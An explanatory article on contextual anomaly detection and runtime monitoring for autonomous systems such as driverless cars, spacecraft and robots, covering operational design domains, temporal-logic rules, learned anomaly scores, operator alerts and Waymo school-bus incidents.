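# Contextual anomaly alerts for autonomous systems: detection, operator interfaces and operator response

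## What a contextual anomaly is and who has to be told

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car, delivery drone, underwater glider, spacecraft or software agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer). Designers cannot foresee every situation such a system will meet, so many add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system while it operates and flags departures from what the designers expected. When a departure needs a person's attention, the monitor sends an alert to an operator, the person responsible for responding.

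A contextual anomaly is behaviour or data that is abnormal in its circumstances, although the same values would be normal in others. For example, driving at 50 km/h is normal on a main road but dangerous when passing a school bus that has stopped to let children off. Driverless cars have passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

The usual definitions come from *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of methods for finding patterns in data that do not conform to expected behaviour. A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out from all the others, such as a car travelling at 190 km/h, which is odd wherever the car is. A contextual anomaly stands out only in a particular context. A collective anomaly is a group of related observations that is odd as a group, even if each one is ordinary, such as the speeds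 of a car that alternates between 50 and 30 km/h every few seconds on an empty main road.

To find a contextual anomaly, an analyst sorts the data's attributes into two kinds. Contextual attributes describe the circumstances, here the type of road, whether there is a bus, and whether its warning lights are flashing. Behavioural attributes describe what happens in those circumstances, here the speed. The survey gives the example of a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week. For that shopper, spending $1,000 in a week in July would be a contextual anomaly.

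With *b* for behaviour and *c* for context, a point detector looks for behaviour with a low overall probability *p(b)*, and a contextual detector looks for a low conditional probability *p(b | c)*. In an invented log of 10,000 seconds of driving, the car travels at about 50 km/h for 4,000 seconds, so *p(b)* is 0.4 and the speed looks normal. Only 20 of the seconds are beside a stopped school bus, and the car never exceeds 10 km/h in them, so 50 km/h would be unprecedented in that context. Using context leaves less evidence, since this judgement rests on 20 seconds of driving instead of 10,000.

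Chandola and colleagues note that a point or collective anomaly may also be a contextual one once the analyst takes context into account. Alternating between 50 and 30 km/h is odd on an empty road but routine in heavy traffic. In their account, people define the context when they formulate the problem, and defining it is easy in some fields and hard in others. If a monitor's designers record speed and road type but not buses, the monitor will always pass 50 km/h as normal, however good its statistics are.

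### The expected envelope

The reference for an autonomous system's normal behaviour is its expected envelope, the range of conditions and behaviour within which engineers designed and tested it to work. For road vehicles, engineers list the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in an operational design domain (ODD). Hawkins explains why such limits exist in guidance for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. For instance, a vehicle's cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at a low angle, so the ODD has to cover lighting.

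An operating envelope has to cover both conditions and behaviour. In 2021 NIST, the US standards institute, proposed an "operating envelope specification", a structured description of the driving environment that people and vehicles could use for calculation, both in testing and on the road. A later NIST framework adds measurable specifications of behaviour. The school bus example shows why an envelope must link the two. A main road with a bus on it may be well within the permitted conditions, and 50 km/h well within the permitted speeds, but the combination is outside the envelope.

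The boundary of the design domain is also less sharp than a written list suggests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may never have learned the sign because it hardly appears in the training images. The detector may also miss a sign because the training process failed, even though the engineers tuned it for the best overall score. In all three cases, the passenger sees only that the car does not respond to the sign.

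The Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* (2022) draws a related distinction in aviation between what people assume to be safe and what is actually safe. Its "safety control envelope" is the real boundary, beyond which preventive and recovery measures have little or no effect. An expected envelope marks what people assume to be safe, so a system can be safe outside it or unsafe inside it.

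### Unusual surroundings, unusual behaviour and failure

An alert may refer to unusual surroundings, unusual behaviour by the system, or a failure. People often confuse these, partly because they often occur together, but each can occur alone.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a widely used taxonomy, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. This can happen because the system breaks its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If a car passes a school bus at 50 km/h because its designers wrote no rule about school buses, it has failed in the second way, even though every component works. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, instead lists hazards due to failures separately from hazards due to insufficient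 specification or performance. The broader definition suits a discussion of alerts better, because the operator has to deal with the passing car whether or not its behaviour is called a failure.

Unusual surroundings don't always make an autonomous system fail. A car may correctly pass a carnival float at the kerb even though nothing like it was in the training data. Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a photograph of a cat far beyond anything in the training set, and an image-recognition network still labelled it as a cat. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) class OOD inputs as threats, meaning that they could cause a failure, but add that a robust model may handle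 them without one.

Unusual behaviour can be harmless, as when a car that normally leaves one metre when passing parked vehicles leaves two. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe a less visible example in robots that learn from human demonstrations. Because people demonstrate the task in different ways and not always well, the robot's software may waver between actions for a while in a run that then succeeds. Unfamiliar camera images don't prove failure either, so their monitor raises an alarm only when the images have been unfamiliar and the actions uncertain over a short period.

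A system can fail without an anomaly, as when a car drives flawlessly to the wrong address. Similarly, the network in the brightened cat example mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog that was similar to its training images.

A worse case is a fleet that passes every stopped school bus at 50 km/h. A monitor trained only on that fleet's logs would learn that this speed is normal beside a stopped bus and would not flag it. The behaviour is abnormal only by an outside standard, such as traffic law or the way careful people drive.

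Some researchers treat anomalies and bad outcomes as one idea. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an anomaly in driving as a deviation that leads to a potential hazard or a system failure. In its simulations, only crashes and driving off the road count. This makes drives easy to label, because there are far fewer kinds of bad outcome than of odd behaviour, and harmless oddities matter little in safety work. But a car that passes the bus at 50 km/h when no child steps out would be labelled normal, even though an operator needs an alert in that case, before anyone knows the outcome.

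### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once the designers have defined what counts as an anomaly, they can score a monitor. A hit is an alert when there is an anomaly, such as when the alert sounds as the car approaches the stopped bus at 50 km/h. A miss is no alert in the same situation. A false alarm is an alert when there is no anomaly, for instance because the monitor misclassifies an empty bus parked in a lay-by as one letting children off. The fourth outcome, no alert when there is no anomaly, accounts for most of a working day.

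These counts depend on the definition used. An alert about the carnival float is a hit for a monitor meant to report unusual surroundings and a false alarm for one meant to report failures. Guérin and colleagues argue that designers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's actual errors. By that standard, a detector of unfamiliar inputs makes two kinds of error. It rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly, which makes the system less available, and it accepts familiar-looking inputs that the model gets wrong, which makes the system less safe.

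Even a correct count of misses doesn't show how much their consequences differ. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision software overlooks objects of unfamiliar types. Overlooking a distant bird probably has no effect, but the drone may crash if it overlooks a nearby tree.

### Who receives the alert

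Operators work in four usual positions, which differ in what the person can see and how long they have.

An operator on board sits in the car or cockpit, or on the ship's bridge. Some operators watch the road or the instruments continuously. Others may attend to something else until they receive a takeover request, an alert to resume control within a limited time. Operators on board can look out of the window, which helps when the anomaly involves a school bus, but they may have only seconds to respond.

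In remote assistance, a car that cannot interpret a scene sends a question and some camera images to a remote operator, who might confirm that the bus ahead is letting children off. The operator usually does not drive the car, and knows only what the images show.

Other operators supervise many machines at once, such as a fleet of drones or robotaxis. Most of the machines need no attention most of the time, so an alert also has to direct the operator to the right one. Distance can further limit the information an operator gets. The University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations*, guidance for people who build monitors for robots, includes the case of an underwater glider that lost a wing. There, the monitor has to detect the anomaly and inform the operator, but when a robot reports by satellite, engineers may have to reduce the amount of data it sends.

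In the last position, a person approves a software agent's actions. The agent proposes a step, such as deleting a database, and waits for approval. Context matters as much here as on the road, because deleting a test copy is routine but deleting the live database is a disaster. The alert comes before the action, and it is difficult to recognise the one request in a long series that should be refused.

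On 21 May 2026, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first global code for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026). In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz points out that the code allows a ship's master to work from a remote operations centre while remaining responsible for the ship's safe operation. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), crew on board and ashore should be able to interpret the autonomous system's outputs, supervise it, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override it if necessary.

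### From detection to recovery

For an alert to prevent harm, several things have to go right in order. The monitor must detect the anomaly (D), the operator must notice the alert (N), judge the situation correctly (J) and act in time (A). The probability that all of this happens is a product in which each factor is conditional on the steps before it:

*P*(recovery) = *P*(D) × *P*(N | D) × *P*(J | D, N) × *P*(A | D, N, J)

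Suppose that cars in a fleet make 1,000 dangerous approaches to stopped school buses. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Approaches still on course for recovery | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects | 0.92 | 920 | 80 |
| Operator notices | 0.90 | 828 | 92 |
| Operator judges correctly | 0.80 | 662 | 166 |
| Operator acts in time | 0.90 | 596 | 66 |

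The product, 0.92 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, is about 0.60, so about four approaches in ten end without a recovery, even though each factor is at least 0.8. A perfect detector would raise the number of recoveries per 1,000 approaches only from 596 to 648. Keeping the old detector but improving judgement from 0.80 to 0.95 would raise it to about 708.

The factors also affect one another. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres a second, so a bus 100 metres ahead is about seven seconds away. An operator who spends five of those seconds studying the image may judge better but act too late. Increasing detection can also reduce noticing. Designers can nearly always catch more anomalies by making a monitor more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose that detection rises to 0.98, but operators grow used to false alarms and notice only 0.80 of the real ones. Recoveries then fall from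 596 to 564, even though the detector catches more anomalies. Because the factors interact, we can't simply multiply a noticing rate from one experiment by a judging rate from another to get the performance of a real system.

The car also keeps moving while the operator thinks. Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor indicates that a component is unreliable. One option is an automatic fallback, as in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a safety framework for automated vehicles. When its monitor detects an unfamiliar scene, it switches from AI-based perception to a simpler non-AI path without waiting for a person to react. The fallback must itself be safe, since a drone that lands whenever it is unsure may land on a busy road. Hodge and colleagues therefore say developers should plan the response to monitor alerts before deployment,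 including the immediate action, the assessment of the alert's impact and the repair of the cause.

If the invented fleet had a fallback that safely stopped the car in half of the 158 approaches where the operator noticed nothing or acted too late, it would save 79 of them and bring the total to 675. The fallback would not help in the 80 approaches that the monitor never detected. It also would not help in the 166 misjudged approaches if the operator had looked at the bus and told the car to carry on.

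## Checking behaviour against written limits

The simplest runtime monitor compares a system's behaviour with limits engineers wrote before deployment. If the limit beside a stopped school bus is 10 km/h and a car is doing 50, the monitor can flag the car without learning from past drives. It would therefore also catch a fleet whose cars pass every stopped bus at 50 km/h. But it works only if someone wrote the right limit and the car can measure everything the limit refers to.

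### Turning an ODD into conditions a computer can check

Engineers often describe an ODD in ordinary language, such as "no heavy rain". To check this automatically, a monitor needs a quantity to measure and a number to compare it with. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives such conditions from a risk analysis of an automated valet parking system. The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces the events that could cause it and the conditions that make those events more likely. It then gives each condition a unit and a range. Heavy rain means at least 0.77 cm an hour, and the densest class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. "No heavy rain" becomes "rain < 0.77", which software can evaluate whenever it has a measurement.

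In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write a whole ODD in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files, so that a computer can check it. Their template accepts only lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres and speed limits from 0 to a global maximum of 30. Engineers must also state which side of the road traffic drives on, because the template has no default. These checks catch mistakes in the document, such as a speed limit of 40. A car still needs a monitor to compare the document with the road, and Skoglund and colleagues note that there is little guidance on connecting the two.

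### Making a limit depend on context

A fixed speed limit can only catch speeds that are wrong everywhere. To catch a contextual anomaly, engineers write the limit as an if-then rule, where the "if" part describes the context and the "then" part limits the behaviour. For example, a car's limit might be 50 km/h on a main road, 30 km/h if visibility is below 60 metres, and 10 km/h if a stopped bus is close. When several limits apply, the lowest one counts. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tests driving software with a similar rule, which compares the car's speed with the limit posted on that road.

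Engineers can also learn such limits from data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran simulations of their parking system and used decision trees, which split data by a series of yes-or-no questions, to find where the system stopped being safe. For one combination of lighting, fog and sun angle, the rules put speeds up to 43.79 km/h inside the ODD and higher speeds outside it. But another rule for the same combination puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside the ODD when there is little rain. A car doing 60 km/h in light rain would be both inside and outside the ODD, so someone has to check learned rules for contradictions before a monitor uses them.

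Sensible driving rules can conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo robotaxi that swerved to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. A monitor that treated every departure from the lane as equally serious would raise an alert about good driving. They therefore rank the rules. A broken rule counts for 2<sup>*m*</sup> points, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it. In their four-rule example, a collision counts for 8 points and passing too close on the right counts for 1. The ranking can also depend on context, because an ambulance on duty may sometimes drive against traffic.

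Small changes in a rule's wording can also change the result. Chang and colleagues compared their ranked rules with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths in 92 scenarios. One rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When they required this only of the car's centre, the path that ranked higher under the rules changed in 69 pairs. Agreement with people fell only from 81% to 79%, so most of the changes did not show in the overall score.

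### Signal temporal logic

Engineers can write rules about changing measurements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language that combines comparisons such as *v* ≤ 10 with words such as "not", "or" and "always". Let *d* be the distance in metres to a stopped school bus with its signals on, and *v* the car's speed in km/h. An invented rule, "whenever the car is within 20 metres of such a bus, its speed is at most 10 km/h", looks like this:

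**G**((*d* < 20) → (*v* ≤ 10))

The **G** stands for "globally", which means at all times in the period considered.

STL can also measure how well a car keeps the rule. This measure, called robustness, is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, define it for their software library, which turns STL rules into monitors. The robustness of a comparison is the distance to the limit, so *v* ≤ 10 has robustness 10 − *v*. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over time. Because "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", the bus rule has this robustness:

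*ρ* = min over time of max(*d* − 20, 10 − *v*)

Suppose that a car 40 metres from the bus is travelling at 36 km/h and brakes gently, losing about 7 km/h each second.

| Time (s) | Distance *d* (m) | Speed *v* (km/h) | *d* − 20 | 10 − *v* | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 20 | −26 | 20 |
| 1 | 31 | 29 | 11 | −19 | 11 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | 4 | −12 | 4 |
| 3 | 19 | 14 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
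| 4 | 16 | 7 | −4 | 3 | 3 |

The smallest value in the last column is −1, so the car broke the rule at three seconds. The margin had already fallen from 20 to 11 to 4. A monitor set to alert at margins below 5 would have sounded a second before the violation, while a yes-or-no check could not have alerted until the car broke the rule.

However, the value of −1 describes the violation poorly. It means that the car would have complied if it had been one metre further back, when the real problem is that it was 4 km/h too fast. The calculation also compares metres with kilometres per hour, so changing the units can change the result. Yamaguchi and colleagues support a variant of STL that treats some variables as fixed inputs and measures only the system's response. With distance as an input, the robustness is −4, which is more useful to an operator.

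In that variant, a rule whose "if" part is false has a robustness of plus infinity, because no behaviour could break it. This is reasonable when there is no bus. But if the car's software wrongly records the bus's signals as off, the car can pass the bus at 50 km/h and still get a robustness of plus infinity.

Rules about future behaviour also delay the alert. Suppose a car must slow to 10 km/h within three seconds of the bus's signals coming on. RTAMT evaluates such a rule only at the end of the period, by which time a car that ignored the signals and continued at 50 km/h would have travelled about 42 metres.

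### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is an automatic fallback that acts before the system breaks a rule. A complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify drives the car most of the time. When a monitor finds that the car is about to cross a limit, a simple controller that engineers trust takes over and brings the car back to a safe state. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe this as an option for systems too complex to prove safe in advance, and note that the safe state may be a degraded one, such as driving slowly.

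The simple controller has to take over well before the limit applies. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 23 metres to slow from 50 to 10 km/h. To comply with the bus rule, which applies from 20 metres, it must start braking 43 metres from the bus. Every half-second of delay in detecting the bus adds about 7 metres to that distance. If the simple controller waited until the car was 20 metres away, the car would still be travelling at about 21 km/h when it reached the bus.

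The braking takes less than three seconds, so there is little point in asking an operator for permission. The system notifies the operator afterwards, and the operator decides what the car should do next. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a paper on driverless car design, reports that researchers increasingly use ODD monitoring in this way. In the work it reviews, the monitor detects that the car is approaching a limit and restricts what the car does before normal driving becomes unsafe. If that is not enough, the car may carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside.

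Unnecessary interventions are also risky. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* that a false report of leaving the ODD can trigger a fallback in dense traffic.

### ODD, OOD and out-of-model-scope monitoring

A car or aircraft can be within all its written limits while the machine-learning model that interprets its camera images is making a mistake. Dario and colleagues therefore divide monitors into three types:

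- **ODD monitors** check whether the operating conditions are permitted. They mostly use written rules, often with data from extra sensors, and engineers can verify and certify them.
- **OOD monitors** check whether an input resembles the training data, even though the conditions are permitted.
- **Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors** look for signs that the model is getting this particular input wrong. They examine the model's internal signals or its output.

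Under this division, many published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors because they use the model's internal signals. When such a detector raises an alarm, an engineer cannot tell whether the input was unusual or the model misread an ordinary one.

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits for a normal approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. The OOD monitor measured four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor compared signals near the network's output with those from correct detections in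 training.

The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives the results as percentages of all the images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
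| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught about 48% of the errors, but they also rejected many images in which the network had found the runway correctly. These wrongly rejected images made up 31.1% of all images. If each rejection caused an alert, only about 24% of the alerts would be for real errors.

The results look weaker still when compared with chance. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, but rejecting the same share at random would catch about 20.5%. The OOD monitor was no better, catching 20% of the errors by rejecting 19% of the images. Only the OMS monitor clearly beat chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. Counting caught errors is a harsh test for an ODD monitor, since an aircraft can be outside its approach limits even when the network finds the runway.

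Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gains are close to the sum of their separate gains. But together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, only slightly more than the roughly 42% that three monitors would catch by rejecting the same shares of images independently and at random.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, fog or excess brightness. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The OMS monitor caught errors on 4.7% of the images. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, but the OOD monitor caught errors on only 6.0%. Dario and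 colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

### What developers use

Limited survey evidence suggests that written limits are common in practice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of people who build autonomous systems. The most common way of monitoring a system in operation was to check the values and ranges of variables (29%), followed by checking requirements (21%). When the monitor found a violation or error, the most common response was to notify a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%).

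The paper describes these figures as percentages of respondents, but they are probably percentages of all answers selected. The 34 people who answered could choose several options, so percentages of people would normally add up to well over 100%. The six listed responses to a violation add up to 97%, which leaves about 3% for write-in answers. If each person had chosen two answers, 30% of the answers would represent about 20 of the 34 people, or 60%. The share of developers whose systems notify an operator is therefore probably higher than 30%, but the published figures do not show how much higher.

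The answers are also old, as Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues collected them between April and June 2019. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning. Among respondents who named an industry, 40% were in the space industry, the largest group, and 9% were in the car industry. The results are therefore weak evidence of how robotaxi companies work today.

### What written limits miss

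Nobody can list every situation in advance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes this point about driving, and Hodge and colleagues add that designers may not even know where a system will operate. Dario and colleagues also note that engineers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the task.

One response is to write the ODD so that anything unlisted counts as outside it. Skoglund and colleagues use this restrictive form rather than a permissive one, which allows everything the engineers have not excluded. Under a restrictive ODD, an unlisted surprise such as a carnival float at the kerb is out of bounds. But a monitor that checks only rain, light, lane width and speed will miss the float, because all four are still within limits. Detecting it requires a monitor that can recognise something unfamiliar, such as a learned out-of-distribution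 (OOD) detector.

The car may also be unable to sense a condition that the engineers did list. The ODD in the runway experiment excluded fog, but the researchers had no weather data for the images, so their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angles. In the thickest simulated fog, the network's error rate rose from 20.2% to 29.3%, and the monitor could not detect that the aircraft had left its ODD.

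Ünal and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could fill such gaps. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs and weather. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the labelled condition in 73% of the images, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 72%, though both models are now old. The researchers judged this accuracy too low for use on board a car, where a missed condition could let the system drive when it should not, but good enough for checking routes in advance with human oversight. They chose images that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, which made the test easier than real driving in that respect.

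When they told GPT-4o to identify the type of road first and then consider only the conditions that fit it, the model found 22% of the conditions, compared with 40% when it chose from one complete list. An early mistake about the road carried over into the later answers. Limits that depend on context have the same weakness. For example, a monitor that chooses a speed limit by road type will apply the wrong limit if it gets the road type wrong.

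A person can also supply the wrong context. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to preliminary findings by US safety investigators, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. A correct rule about stopped school buses would not have helped, because the assistant's answer led the car to treat the rule's condition as unmet.

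Such errors have been hard to remove. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but its cars in Austin committed at least four more violations in the following weeks, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the company met the school district in December to review how it collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

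## Learning what is normal in each context

A monitor can also learn what is normal from records of past operation, so engineers do not have to write every limit themselves. It then computes an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the current behaviour is. To catch contextual anomalies, the score has to use the conditional probability of the behaviour given the context, not its overall probability.

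### Scoring behaviour against its context

A common score is the negative natural logarithm of a probability. For behaviour *x* in context *c*:

score = −ln *p*(*x* | *c*)

Less probable behaviour gets a higher score. In an invented example, a spacecraft's battery averages 20 °C when its heater is on and 8 °C when the heater is off. The readings in each state follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the heater is on half the time. The sensor now reads 20 °C.

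| What the score takes into account | Score for 20 °C |
|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 2.7 |
| Temperature with the heater on | 2.0 |
| Temperature with the heater off | 10.0 |

A monitor that alerts at scores above 6 will not flag this reading if it ignores the heater. If it takes the heater into account and the heater is off, it will raise an alert because the battery is four standard deviations warmer than it should be, possibly because the heater's switch has stuck.

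For a bell curve, the score has a simple form, where *μ<sub>c</sub>* is the average in that context and *σ* is the standard deviation:

score = (*x* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)² / 2*σ*² + constant

The anomaly score depends only on how far a reading is from the value expected in its context. For one heater, an engineer can work out the expected value by averaging past readings. When there are thousands of combinations of commands and conditions, many of which have never occurred, designers train a model to predict the value and use the prediction error as the score.

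### Prediction errors in spacecraft and cranes

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known early monitor of this kind from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The paper used data from the Curiosity rover on Mars and from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. Most spacecraft monitoring at the time used fixed limits for each measurement, which miss anomalies within those limits.

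The researchers trained a separate neural network for each telemetry channel, such as a temperature or a current. They used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which retain information about earlier inputs. At each step, the network predicts the channel's next value from its recent values and the encoded commands sent to the spacecraft. The commands add context missing from the readings. For example, a jump in current is normal just after a command to switch on an instrument.

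The monitor subtracts the prediction from the actual value and smooths the resulting errors over time, because even normal abrupt changes cause brief spikes. It then chooses a threshold from the recent errors:

threshold = mean + *z* × standard deviation

The method tests values of *z*, typically between 2 and 10. For each one, it removes the errors above the threshold and calculates how much the mean and standard deviation of the remaining errors fall. A threshold scores higher if the fall is large, and lower if it removes many errors or many separate groups of errors. The chosen threshold therefore tends to isolate a few extreme episodes, and it moves as the channel becomes noisier or quieter. However, a slowly worsening fault could raise the threshold along with the errors.

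A further step removes weak candidates. In one example, two suspected anomalies had peak errors of 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest normal error was 0.00994. The error drops 23% from the first value to the second and 7% from the second to the third. With a minimum drop of 10%, the monitor keeps the larger peak as an anomaly and reclassifies the smaller one as normal.

Using one network per channel also helps the engineers who receive an alert, because it directs them to a particular measurement. Hundman and colleagues note that an alert is of limited value to engineers if it gives no information about the nature of the problem.

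The NASA data, which became a standard benchmark, is a weak test of whether a monitor uses context. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found that in about half of the NASA examples the anomaly differs from normal values by many orders of magnitude. A fixed limit would catch these anomalies. In other examples, a varying signal suddenly becomes constant, which a single line of code can detect. They judged perhaps 10% of the examples to be even mildly challenging. In three of the NASA recordings, more than half of the test data is one continuous stretch marked as anomalous, although real anomalies are rare.

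Other benchmarks had similar problems. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 series in a Yahoo collection with one line of code each, though they tuned the numbers in that line to each series. This makes high scores on such data poor evidence of progress, but they stress that it does not make the published methods useless.

Researchers still disagree about how to test anomaly detectors. Wu and Keogh recommend exactly one anomaly per series, so that a method only has to find its location. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a newer detection method, lists this among the unrealistic assumptions of older benchmarks. A test with one guaranteed anomaly cannot show how often a monitor raises false alarms, which Wu and Keogh say researchers should measure separately. *PaAno* also rejects "point adjustment", a scoring rule that counts an entire anomaly as detected if the monitor flags any moment in it. Under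 that rule, one lucky alarm during a 100-second anomaly counts as 100 seconds of correct detection.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) tests context more directly, by monitoring a real robotic crane while five people took turns driving it. A neural network predicts the crane's next position from its recent movements and the driver's command. The monitor divides the prediction error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty, so an error counts for less when the movement is hard to predict.

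The network also needs to account for the crane's physical properties, such as motor strength. If it used an up-to-date estimate that reflected a weakened motor, it could predict the weak movements correctly, and the fault would produce no prediction error. The researchers therefore base the predictions on an estimate from normal operation and use changes in the current estimate as a separate warning sign.

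The researchers recorded 80 normal runs and 160 with an anomaly, either a collision with the load or a weakened motor. They measured average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct across different thresholds. Random scores achieved 0.17. With accurate motion-capture data, two methods that ignore how the crane moves over time achieved 0.29 and 0.40, while a physics simulator that predicts the next position achieved 0.77. AWARE was only 3% better than the best alternative on the motion-capture data, but 26% better when all the data came from ordinary cameras. It identified the weakened motor in 88% of cases where the loss of strength was within its training range. The researchers excluded runs in which something blocked the cameras, which is a common problem in real use.

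### Distance and reconstruction

Other monitors measure how far a reading is from past normal readings. Some use the distance to the nearest normal readings, and others use the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average relative to how much normal data varies in that direction.

Reconstruction monitors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Trained only on normal data, the network usually rebuilds normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly, so the monitor uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on force and movement data from three industrial robot tasks. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal case gets a higher score than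 a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The monitor detected failures in plugging in cables and driving screws, such as a misaligned plug or a blocked screw hole, with an AUROC above 0.96. In polishing, it reliably detected only severe failures. The polishing tests included subtle problems, such as the wrong grade of sandpaper and a part less than 3 cm out of place.

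Distance and reconstruction methods often score behaviour and context together. The rules of probability show what this does to the score:

−ln *p*(*x*, *c*) = −ln *p*(*x* | *c*) − ln *p*(*c*)

The last term is high whenever the context is rare, even if the behaviour is normal for that context. If the battery heater were on only 1% of the time, this term would add 4.6 to the score whenever it was on. A normal temperature of 20 °C would then score 6.6, above the threshold of 6. Such a monitor flags normal behaviour in unusual surroundings, which is a serious problem for robots whose surroundings change.

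### FIPER: unfamiliar scenes and uncertain plans

Römer and colleagues address this problem with FIPER, a failure monitor for robots that learn from human demonstrations. The robot's policy is the software that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. It plans a short series of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the scene is and how uncertain the plans are.

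FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, which compares the outputs of two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights, so its outputs are arbitrary but consistent. The predictor network is trained to reproduce those outputs for scenes from successful runs. It becomes accurate on similar scenes but isn't trained on others, so the two outputs tend to differ more in an unfamiliar scene. Both networks receive the policy's internal encoding of the images, so the score is more likely to reflect differences that affect the policy.

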